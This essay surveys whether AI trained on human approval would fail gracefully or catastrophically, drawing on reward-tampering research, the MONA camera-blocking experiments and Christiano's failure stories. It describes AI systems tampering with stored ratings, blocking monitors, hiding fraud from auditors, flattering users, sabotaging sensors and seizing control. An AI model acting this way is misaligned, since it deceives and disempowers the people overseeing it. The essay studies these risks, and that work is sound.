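# Whether approval-optimizing AI would fail gracefully or catastrophically

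## What approval-optimizing AI is, and what counts as failing gracefully

An approval-optimizing AI chooses its actions so that people will rate it highly. Developers train most large AI models partly on human ratings, and a system that learns from ratings may pursue the ratings, or something close to them, instead of what is good for the people who give them. Researchers disagree about what would happen if a very capable system did this. Some expect a slow decay in which measures of satisfaction keep rising while life gets worse. Others expect mistakes that people would notice and fix, and still others expect the system to take control of whatever produces the approval.

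The *overseer* is the person or group whose approval the AI optimizes for. People's *interests* are what is actually good for them, or what they would endorse if well informed. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something people care about, as reported satisfaction is for a good life.

### How approval enters training

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it wide knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three stages in which developers then reshape it. First, they fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. Second, they have it write several responses to the same request, ask people which they prefer, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. Third, they have the language model write more responses, the reward model gives each one a score, called the *reward*,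 and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The usual reward model rests on a formula known as Bradley–Terry, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives as the standard choice. Each response gets a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

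Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. The reward model therefore estimates which response people pick when they see two side by side. Its scores reflect whether a response was good for them only to the extent that they could tell. These estimates are least reliable for responses unlike those in the training data, so developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model being trained on the scores drifts from an earlier version of itself.

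In practice, developers repeat the cycle with fresh data, and they often use an AI judge instead of human raters, which is cheaper but can pass on the judge's biases. They also mix approval with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewards for ChatGPT that cover correctness, safety and helpfulness as well as whether users like the answer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the reward model and reward only answers that are verifiably right. Such checks leave little room for gaining reward by pleasing people, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* notes that they do not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Giving advice and running a public service are such tasks, and people's ratings are often the best available measure of how well they are done. A system that optimizes only approval is therefore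 an idealization of current models, though it is closer to them in fields where results are hard to verify.

### What the system might be pursuing

Good scores in training are compatible with several different goals. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which is mostly about arithmetic, puts three of them next to each other in a short discussion of how AI systems might corrupt their own feedback. A system might pursue *approval of actions*: the overseer rates a proposed action on its apparent merits, before anyone sees what comes of it. It might pursue *approval of results*: the overseer waits, looks at how things turned out and rates that. Or it might pursue the *stored rating*, the number that sits in a computer at the far end of the rating process. (The *rating process* is the whole chain of people, sensors, records and computers that expresses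 and stores approval.)

Suppose a city hands its security service to an AI system. The system sends out patrols, answers emergency calls, runs the street cameras and publishes the crime figures. In a monthly survey, residents rate how safe they feel from 0 to 10.

If the system pursues approval of actions, it carries out whichever plans a panel of residents would rate highest in advance. The panel rates foot patrols outside the railway station highly but marks down a long investigation into fraud against pensioners, because it sees little point in it. The system has some reason to describe its plans flatteringly, but no reason to make next year's residents easier to please, since no later rating counts towards today's choice. The city gets showy and rather unambitious policing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a design of this kind in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*.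 His agent takes the action that its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length.

If the system pursues approval of results, it plans how to get high survey ratings. Preventing crime raises the average rating, but so does keeping crime out of the news, discouraging complaints, or teaching residents to expect less. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes law enforcement that makes people feel increasingly safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Such a system still needs residents to be there to answer the survey and to say that they feel safe.

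If the system pursues the stored rating, it can get a 10 in the city's database by making residents content or by writing the 10 itself. Once it has written the 10, the only remaining threat to its goal is anyone who might change the number back, including the city's own staff.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the system receives. A system can make the two differ by corrupting the information that goes into the calculation, altering the program that calculates, or interfering with the feedback that updates the program. In the city, these would be forged survey forms, a doctored averaging program, and pressure on the officials who revise the questionnaire. A system whose goal is for residents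 to approve of the results gains nothing from doctoring the average, but one whose goal is a high stored rating could use all three methods. "The stored rating" is itself ambiguous, since Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a system might overwrite the number that training uses while the logged score stays low.

The difference between approving actions and approving results shows up in trained systems. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a small grid world in which a program earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. There are two blocks. A camera watches the hole and ends the round when it sees a block go in, so the program should score once. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action *a* in situation *s* that maximizes

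r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where *r* is the reward now, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps, E marks an expected value, and γ discounts the future. With a long enough horizon, the program learned to park one block in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. The alternative that Farquhar and colleagues propose drops the later rewards and maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's advance estimate of how much the action will help. That program left the camera alone.

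Approving actions has to be kept strictly separate from approving results, though. In another of their experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. When the researchers replaced the overseer's advance estimate with a score given after the decision had played out, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. A residents' panel that rates a patrol plan only after seeing the next survey would also be approving results instead of actions.

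Approval of actions has its own weakness, because the rater can misjudge the action. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, recount a case in which human raters trained a claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked as if it was holding the ball. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives a hypothetical case in which the user approves a result. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant, the assistant hacks the booking system and gives them somebody else's, and the user, who sees only a reservation, clicks thumbs-up.

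When a system has few options, its goal makes little difference to its behaviour. Mending street lamps, for example, pleases the panel, improves the survey results and raises the number in the database. Once the system has more options, these goals lead to different behaviour, and we can't tell from its training record which one it has. Researchers have begun to test for this directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader (whatever assigns the score) favours a certain coding style and another authority wants the opposite. In the other set, their preferences are swapped. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive points in a training run, before any safety training, and found that copies of later versions sided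 with the grader more. This is good evidence that some models act on beliefs about what earns reward, but it doesn't show whether they seek the grader's favourable judgement or the record of it, or whether they want either for its own sake.

### Four tests for a failure

Whether a failure is graceful depends on four questions:

1. Are people alive?
2. Do they know what is wrong?
3. Can they act on it?
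4. Can they still recover what they have lost?

A failure is *graceful* if the answer to all four questions is yes. A *catastrophic* failure kills people on a vast scale or permanently ends their ability to steer the future. Many bad outcomes fall in between, such as a fault in the emergency line that kills two hundred people before the city repairs it.

Residents may know that the security service is a sham but have no means of dismissing it. Or they may have every legal power to dismiss it but see no reason to, because they don't know it is a sham. It also matters who knows, because the city has not passed the second test in any useful sense if one engineer understands the problem but nobody with authority believes her.

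Existing scales for loss of control cover similar questions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Its three grades are "deviation", which is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control, which is costly but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. It also finds that official definitions disagree on the fourth question. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows that people might regain control, while the International AI Safety Report counts control as lost only where there is no clear path to regaining it. The playbook leaves human disempowerment out of its scale as too uncertain. An assessment of approval-optimizing AI has to include it, because one of the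 main outcomes in dispute is that people survive but have no say.

A gradual failure can still be catastrophic, so speed is not among the tests. Some writers do treat catastrophe as sudden; the philosopher Toby Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues instead that smaller disruptions can accumulate and weaken institutions until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) takes up a related point that Nick Bostrom made in 2002, that early choices can determine where a decline ends, even though it may take a long time to play out. A slow decline also doesn't require AI systems to rebel. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work around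 or against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors.

Sudden failures can be repairable. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. It completed the release the next day. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User ratings had not revealed the problem before release because the people who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI overruled a few expert testers who thought it "felt" slightly off. The repair was easy because OpenAI still had an older model and fully controlled its own servers.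 Recovery would be harder for a city that depended on one system for its emergency calls.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That moves training away from approval of single replies and towards approval of results. It should reward flattery less, but it also gives a capable system a reason to change what satisfies its users, a danger that *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* describes.

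The table uses the security service again, with the city standing in for the world.

| | Graceful | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Over five years residents report feeling safer while burglaries rise. Auditors compare the survey with insurance claims, and the city changes the measure. | Over decades independent crime records, complaints offices and rival services wither away. Residents feel safe, and can neither find out otherwise nor replace the system. |
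| **Sudden** | An update makes the system send false all-clear messages. Residents catch it within days and the city restores the old version. | In one night the system takes over the survey computers and locks out the city's staff, who never get back in. |

### Three positions and five disagreements

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slow failure in which AI makes institutions far better at raising measures of satisfaction than at serving the interests those measures are meant to track. People gradually lose control of events, and there may be no moment when they agree that something has gone wrong.

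On the graceful-failure view, an AI that seeks human approval needs living humans who would object to being deceived or excluded if they found out. Its errors would therefore show up as disappointing service, which people would notice and correct.

On the abrupt-failure view, the surest way for a very capable system to keep its ratings high is to take control of whatever produces them and stop anyone from interfering. The system would behave well until it was strong enough to do this, and then fail all at once.

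Approval-optimizing AI could fail gracefully at first and catastrophically once it is more capable. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that systems that seek good scores are initially safer than many alternatives, because they are easy to satisfy and tend to misbehave where developers can see it. It also predicts that, with enough capability, taking over becomes the most reliable way for them to secure even a modest goal.

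The positions part on five points:

- What training on approval makes a system want. The graceful-failure view is most at home with approval of actions, the slow-failure view with approval of results, and the abrupt-failure view with the stored rating.
- How far approval and interests separate when a capable system pushes hard on approval. If they stay close together, a system with the wrong goal still does mostly good work.
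- Whether people notice. Dragan argues that a system which knows its goal is not what people want has a reason to hide the fact, whereas one that sincerely misunderstands them will act in the open and give them chances to correct it.
- Whether people who have noticed can still act, given how much they may depend on the system by then and how strongly it may resist.
- How bad it would be to lose control and remain alive and content. By the definition above, a permanent loss of control is a catastrophe, but someone who cares mainly about survival and happiness could accept the definition and still rank that outcome a long way from extinction.

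## The case for slow failure: measures of satisfaction displace what people need

In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that machine learning will make trial and error far more powerful but do much less for work that depends on understanding. He starts with an example of each. A campaign manager who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages on voters like him, keep the ones that work and test variations of those. A friend who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no quick measure of success, so she has to understand both the issues and Bob.

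### From easy measures to lost control

Christiano gives five pairs of goals of this kind:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making them feel less uncertain | Increasing what they know about the world |
| Raising their reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
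| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

An approval-optimizing system works in the left-hand column, since ratings arrive quickly and in bulk.

Organisations already favour what they can measure. A police chief can show the mayor that complaints have fallen, but not how many burglaries the police prevented. Machine learning widens the gap because a computer can search through far more strategies than a person can, as long as each one can be scored. Progress in the right-hand column still depends on people understanding what they are doing. So far, people have had a lot of influence over where society goes by thinking and arguing about the future they want. Christiano expects this kind of reasoning to gradually lose out to reasoning developed through trial and error on measurable goals.

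He describes the result in four institutions. Companies use profit to measure the value they deliver to consumers, and eventually make most of that profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies try to use their money to change the world, but their advisers only convince them that they have. The police create a false sense of security and coerce citizens who might complain. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and eventually the best way to do this is to stop people from perceiving the problems. The corruption of lawmaking does the most damage, because a working legislature could have restrained the companies, the advisers and the police.

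For a while people can cope by spotting bad proxies, improving them and banning the worst abuses. If an AI security service keeps its survey ratings up by discouraging complaints, the city council can start counting hospital admissions for assault as well. But as the systems grow more complicated, designing good patches becomes too hard for unaided people, so they hand that job to AI too. The new system also learns by trial and error, so somebody has to score its patches, and the council can only do that with a further measure, such as whether its auditors find the new crime statistics convincing. The argument depends most on this step, because people can keep correcting the systems as long as they can judge a patch on its merits.

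Once they can't, the systems already in place oppose large-scale reform. A reform that makes the economy look worse for two years lowers the score of every system whose job is to make it look prosperous, so those systems will work against it even if they don't seek power for its own sake. Part II of the essay covers systems that do. Some countries may slow down anyway, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano expects much of the public to sense that something is wrong and push for misdirected reforms. Intellectuals disagree about whether there is a problem, partly because people really are getting richer.

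The economist Robin Hanson objected that the large literature on untrustworthy agents contains nothing like this. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he discusses *agency rents*, the extra an agent can earn because the employer can't see everything the agent knows and does. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find that these rents are modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom and doubts that the child would do worse by choosing smarter people.

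Christiano's answer appears in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, co-written by Tom Davidson. Christiano says his argument needs only ordinary rents, because AI systems that collect them across the whole economy will accumulate influence. People can then be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. He compares this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. Davidson and his co-author also looked for models in which the employer reasons less well than the agent and found only two papers, so the literature hardly covers Hanson's monarch.

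On this reading, people's lives may go well by most standards while they lose their say over the future. That weakens an objection the essay credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, which is that life has kept getting better since the industrial revolution even as people have relied on more proxies and optimized them harder. Christiano also expects life to improve for as long as the patching works. He has to show that it will stop working, and in 2019 he mostly asserted this.

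### A story in which every report is good

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how this might happen. "Outer" refers to the choice of training objective. The AI systems in the story do learn the objective people gave them, which is roughly to make things look good to human judges with excellent instruments, and this leads to disaster.

AI systems come to run factories, warehouses and construction sites, manage investments, and design weapons and other AI systems. At first people approve plans that look sensible to them. Soon they no longer know what the robots in a factory are doing, or why one design beats another, so they judge results instead of actions. Products sell, account balances rise, and cities survive simulated wars unharmed. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano said he expects this shift because the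 less people understand a field, the more they have to do what the AI proposes and see how it turns out.

Judging AI systems by their results goes wrong early on, in ways that people can fix. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine from outside. People respond by checking for longer and from more angles. They penalize an adviser heavily if its profits later turn out to be fraudulent, they audit the auditors, and they watch the city by satellite. They install a hundred cameras in case someone tampers with one. The systems learn to produce good early reports and to keep anything from looking suspicious the next year.

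A system can avoid those penalties by not cheating, or by cheating and making sure nobody ever finds out. In his talk, Christiano said it was unclear to him which of these behaviors training would produce. Extra cameras make concealment harder, but a system that learns to conceal things despite them will be very good at it.

Meanwhile, people stop understanding what protects them. When untraceable drones threaten to rob and kidnap people, governments introduce rules and surveillance that tie each attack to an owner. Hardly anyone can explain how the rules work, though everyone can see that the streets are safe. Treaties between countries become just as hard to understand.

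For a time, watchdogs can still explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, nobody can tell a true warning from a false one. One AI auditor reports no problem, while another, trained to be more sceptical, always reports one but can never demonstrate it in terms people understand. Inspectors take a factory apart and trace a component along the supply chain without learning what the component is for. They can't tell whether the factory makes widgets or weapons unless they ask another AI system.

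For much of the story, people could still shut everything down while experts investigated. But a country that did this alone would give up any hope of keeping up militarily, and its own AI systems can accurately forecast what would follow. People also have new homes and excellent products, and they are healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

In the end, the systems for detecting problems fail completely, and every report is good even though people are dead or powerless. Machines sabotage sensors or destroy them too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

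This slow failure ends abruptly when the systems take over whatever produces the approval, as the abrupt-failure view predicts. The two views differ over when people lose their chance to prevent this. In Christiano's story, the ending doesn't surprise the experts, and they can't point to a sudden event that they could have stopped had they known. They had lost their chance by the time real and bogus warnings looked alike.

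A reader asked Christiano why an AI inspector wouldn't earn an enormous reward by exposing the plot. He agreed that one would, if it could explain the plot in terms people understood. The story assumes that it can't, because the plans don't look clearly bad to people even after every catch has been pointed out. They might involve interacting computer systems, or machines designed by other machines, whose behaviour people can't work out. This is a demanding assumption, because seizing data centres and disabling the world's sensors would have many parts, and people would need to understand only one of them to raise the alarm. Christiano called the assumption one of the big ways the story is gloomier than what he expects.

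### How the story could go otherwise

The story isn't a forecast. Christiano says that alignment is somewhat harder in it than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He puts it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also lists conditions that would change it:

- The story allows about three years between a world that already seems rather strange and one in which AI progress runs away from people entirely. If the change takes closer to thirty years, people have time to solve the problems and the danger is much smaller. A faster change makes it worse.
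- If society is less competent and less united, everything may become a mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud and theft all over the place while the institutions that should correct them collapse.
- If the systems learn a goal other than making things look good to people, they probably fail sooner. A system that cares only about the data entering its own training has to seize just the computers it runs on. One with some unrelated goal only has to stop people from taking back control. Christiano thinks these cases offer more technical ways out, but that adding sensors would help much less.
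- If AI systems can do enough of the alignment research themselves, people may solve the problem in time. The story assumes that the problem resists even this.

The slow phase might also be short. In the comments on his 2019 essay, Christiano said Part I was misleading about this, because the phase could seem brief to an onlooker. He expected a takeover by force to follow in perhaps a year. He had focused on the slow phase because he thought it contained the last chances to prevent the disaster.

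Another commenter doubted that people could stay in such a halfway state for long. People who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the manipulation, and anyone who could no longer undo it would lose nearly everything. If that is right, a long era of contented powerlessness is unlikely, and slow failure mainly describes how people would miss their last chance to undo the manipulation.

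### Dantzig's diet

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), by the pseudonymous writer Grue_Slinky, raises three objections to Part I but doesn't claim that any is decisive. One concerns George Dantzig, the mathematician who devised the simplex algorithm in 1947, a method for finding the best solution to certain problems within fixed limits. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) reproduces Dantzig's account of applying the algorithm to his own diet.

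In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let an IBM 701 computer choose his meals from more than 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. He wanted to feel as full as possible, and he used the weight of the food minus the weight of its water as a proxy for fullness. His data listed vinegar as containing no water, so the first menu included 500 gallons of it, and he removed vinegar from the list.

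The next day the computer's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig stirred four of them into a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes. The next menu included two pounds of bran a day and, once he had limited bran, the one after that included two pounds of molasses. His wife, Anne, then took over and put him on a diet she devised using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

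Grue_Slinky argues that people normally try a powerful new method on everything, quickly notice where it gives silly answers, and keep it for the problems it solves. Computers, for example, could only work on what people could turn into arithmetic, yet after decades of using them people still care about love, honour and justice.

One commenter pointed out that Dantzig was free to ignore his computer. The systems in Part I act on their own and make subtler mistakes, so they may do something unexpected before anyone realizes. Another commenter thought that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, probably more than 90%, and that there is little historical precedent for that. The details of the diet give some support to both sides. Nobody was harmed, and the menus turned out to be useful. But Dantzig's patches never produced a diet he could live on, because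 each one exposed something else he had forgotten to specify. He avoided trouble easily because the errors were ridiculous and appeared before dinner, and because Anne could plan a diet without the computer.

In many uses of AI those conditions hold, and a bad measure causes minor problems until somebody soon removes it. They don't hold in Christiano's story, where people can't recognise the errors and nobody is left who could run the factories by hand. The objection is therefore strong only against the early part of the story.

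### Whether the process has begun

Grue_Slinky also saw no evidence of Part I in 2019, even though machine learning was already widely used. One defender of Part I granted that AI had very little economic impact so far, but counted concerns about bias in AI as early evidence, since nobody can measure how fairly a system classifies people. Others pointed to social media, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a feed built to maximize clicks also pushes users toward extreme views, because people with such views are more predictable and click more reliably.

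Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed several widely read arguments against such recommender systems and found them weak. In one interview, the critic Tristan Harris agreed that WhatsApp, which has no recommender system, also did terrible harm. Shah also noted that a recommender doesn't deliberately make plans in new situations, as the AI systems that worry alignment researchers would. He thought even mediocre data should outweigh armchair theories on either side.

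In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users what they thought of the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking kept people on the site for longer. The tweets it chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Yet users didn't prefer the political tweets it selected, so the ranking increased engagement, a proxy, without giving people more of the political content they said they wanted.

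It is less clear that the ranking changes people to make them click. The experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) suggest a simpler mechanism, which doesn't require the system to have learned that people with extreme views engage more. Because these people do engage more, a ranking that rewards engagement moves the content they like up the list, where more moderate users then click on it too. Clicks on extreme content rose by about 20%.

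Feeds can change opinions, though. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more and shifted towards more conservative positions. According to a press release from Nature Asia, the effects persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. That might explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which switched the ranking off, found no political effect. It also suggests that turning a system off doesn't always undo its effects. But the study doesn't confirm Russell's theory, because becoming more conservative isn't the same as becoming more predictable.

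The most direct evidence concerns persuasion and truth, the first of Christiano's pairs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements on an issue before and after the conversation, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. In one experiment, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose among at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. With open models tuned only for general conversation, this moved opinion by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

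The differences were larger between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its training to show why. The researchers also estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive options would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A user of such a system would therefore hear between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, along with roughly three times as many true ones.

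The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. Models persuade by making many claims, and they become less accurate as they do so. This fits Christiano's account, which assumes only that nothing in the campaign manager's method keeps Bob's beliefs true, not that the manager wants Bob to believe falsehoods.

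As of 2026, critics can no longer object that there is no sign of the opening steps of Part I. Proxies have diverged from goals in deployed systems, and optimizing for persuasion can make a model less truthful. There is still no comparable evidence for the later steps, in which people can no longer judge the patches and the systems resist reform. In all of these studies, outside researchers found the problem with surveys, fact-checking or randomized trials, and people could understand what had gone wrong.

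Milli and colleagues simulated a fix that ranked tweets by what users said they valued, and the selected tweets contained less anger and hostility. The new ranking may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with, so it would need fixing too. But people could identify that problem without an AI system.

### Why measurement matters more than other weaknesses

Grue_Slinky also objects that Christiano has picked out one weakness of machine learning among many. Machine learning does better with huge datasets than with small ones, so it might speed up microeconomics more than macroeconomics, since a country produces only a few hundred data points on its output. It might also be bad at reasoning about causes. Grue_Slinky suspects that one could write a similar list of possible failures for any such weakness.

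One commenter in the discussion thought the other weaknesses would probably fade as the technology improves. Systems that learn from unlabelled data, for instance, depend less on large collections of examples prepared by people. The commenter thought the problem most likely to remain was getting a system to do what people mean, and not just what they measure.

A stronger reason to single out measurement is that a system pursuing a bad measure gets excellent scores, so people give it more to do. By contrast, people stop relying on a system that lacks data on the economy once they see its bad forecasts.

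However, goals that seem hard to measure can move into the easy-to-measure column, which weakens Christiano's argument. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the accuracy of nearly half a million political claims made by chatbots, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals. They also found that training models on past persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making the models detectably more persuasive. AI can thus help people measure things they previously couldn't, and developers could reward accuracy directly. The accuracy of individual claims is still only a proxy for helping Bob decide, since a clever enough campaign can mislead him about Alice using only true statements.

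## The case that people stay alive, informed and able to correct the system

Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent in 2014, five years before he wrote *What failure looks like*, and expected its mistakes to be mild and easy to fix. Parts of his argument also support the broader hope that even a crude approval-seeking system would leave people alive, aware of what it is doing and able to change it.

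### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano's essay on Arbital calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Arthur takes the action *a* that maximizes

E[Hugh's rating of *a* after long thought]

Hugh might take a few hours to choose a rating from 0 to 1. He rarely has to do this in reality, because Arthur only needs to predict the rating, so Hugh can oversee many such agents. The imagined Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Christiano is wary of giving him much more than a few hours, since very long reflection might change his priorities or convince him that he lives in a simulation.

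Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits how well Arthur does. In chess, he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when Arthur can see better ones.

If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything superficially, Christiano expects Arthur to become lackadaisical. Hugh would soon notice, unless he had deliberately approved of actions that concealed the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal about the world is more dangerous. Any correction would leave it with less of what it pursues, so it has a reason to hide the error and resist repair. Poor ratings make Arthur's actions worse, but they don't make him resist correction, and if Hugh starts paying attention, Arthur will follow the better ratings.

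A mistake in the ratings can also make an agent reckless rather than listless, without making it hostile. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, Arthur should drive, because there is a 99% chance that driving is best. To prevent this, Hugh has to penalize driving onto a collapsing bridge much more than needless caution.

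Apathy is also less dangerous than a consistent bias, because careless ratings don't consistently favour anything. If Hugh overrates confident plans, Arthur can exploit that. In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano says the highest-rated action might be one that Hugh misunderstands, or one that comes with an argument tailored to his weaknesses. In an extreme case, opening the proposal might let it take over Hugh's computer and, with it, the ratings.

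Christiano thinks these dangers are manageable because Arthur can only gain from fooling Hugh about the immediate action. Arthur can't search through every possible future for one that scores well. Hugh can also have two equally capable AI systems argue for rival proposals, and use slightly weaker ones to look for flaws in the rating process beforehand. Ideally, approval would also guide how Arthur thinks. Since Hugh would disapprove of a search for ways to trick him, Arthur wouldn't start one.

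Small experiments support the prediction about careless ratings. In the grid world with the camera and the two blocks, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the overseer's advance estimates. When the agent considered only its next step, noisier estimates made it more likely to fail at the task. Letting it plan further ahead restored its performance, but when it planned far enough ahead, it went back to blocking the camera. An inattentive overseer therefore gets a weak agent, but also has a reason to strengthen it by letting it plan for results.

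*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a more realistic overseer in the same world. In the data released with the original experiments, the program cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two models that learned from examples to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run the program never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This looks like Christiano's listless agent, but the program may not have learned enough to cheat, because Heath trained it for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

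### Why an agent might help people correct it

In 2017 Christiano extended the argument to *corrigibility*, a disposition to help people correct, redirect or shut down a system without resisting or misleading them. He argued that an approval-directed agent needs no special mechanism for this. If its overseer presses the off button, the agent stops because the overseer would rate stopping higher than continuing.

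Arthur could predict that Hugh doesn't want anyone to lie to him or lock him out of his own computer, even with a poor idea of which charity Hugh would want to support. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such predictions seem easy only to humans. Christiano replied that recognising that a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the plan, so a system clever enough to deceive Hugh strategically could also tell that he would object. He also expected developers to get plenty of early evidence on whether their systems could make these predictions.

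He contrasted this with an agent that accepts correction only because it shares Hugh's long-term goals. Even a slight difference between their goals would make them adversaries, since the agent would see a correction as a step towards the wrong future. Arthur's cooperation doesn't depend on agreeing with Hugh about the future.

Christiano also expected errors to shrink over time. An agent that only roughly understands Hugh's preferences can still predict that Hugh would like it to understand them better, so it will help him improve its understanding. If it designs a successor, it will try to make one that follows Hugh's preferences and not its own distorted version of them. Christiano called the region in which this happens a *basin of attraction*, because systems that start anywhere inside it move towards the same place. He compared the situation to walking along the bottom of a ravine,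 where a stumble does little harm, rather than crossing a balance beam.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubts that this process reaches the errors that matter most. He compares it to designing a new kind of cargo ship and testing it on a lake. The builders will find and fix leaks and drag, but they need a theory of how waves and rust affect the ship to learn whether it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The storm stands for the situation after an AI system has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers can train away every fault they see before then, but they won't know whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test.

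Some of Gillen's examples fit Arthur because they are about people who behave well to please an imagined overseer. If the overseer stays simple while the person grows cleverer, the person can win any argument with him. If the person consults the overseer only when the overseer seems to know more, the overseer eventually becomes irrelevant. If the person imagines the overseer in great detail, the details include his blind spots.

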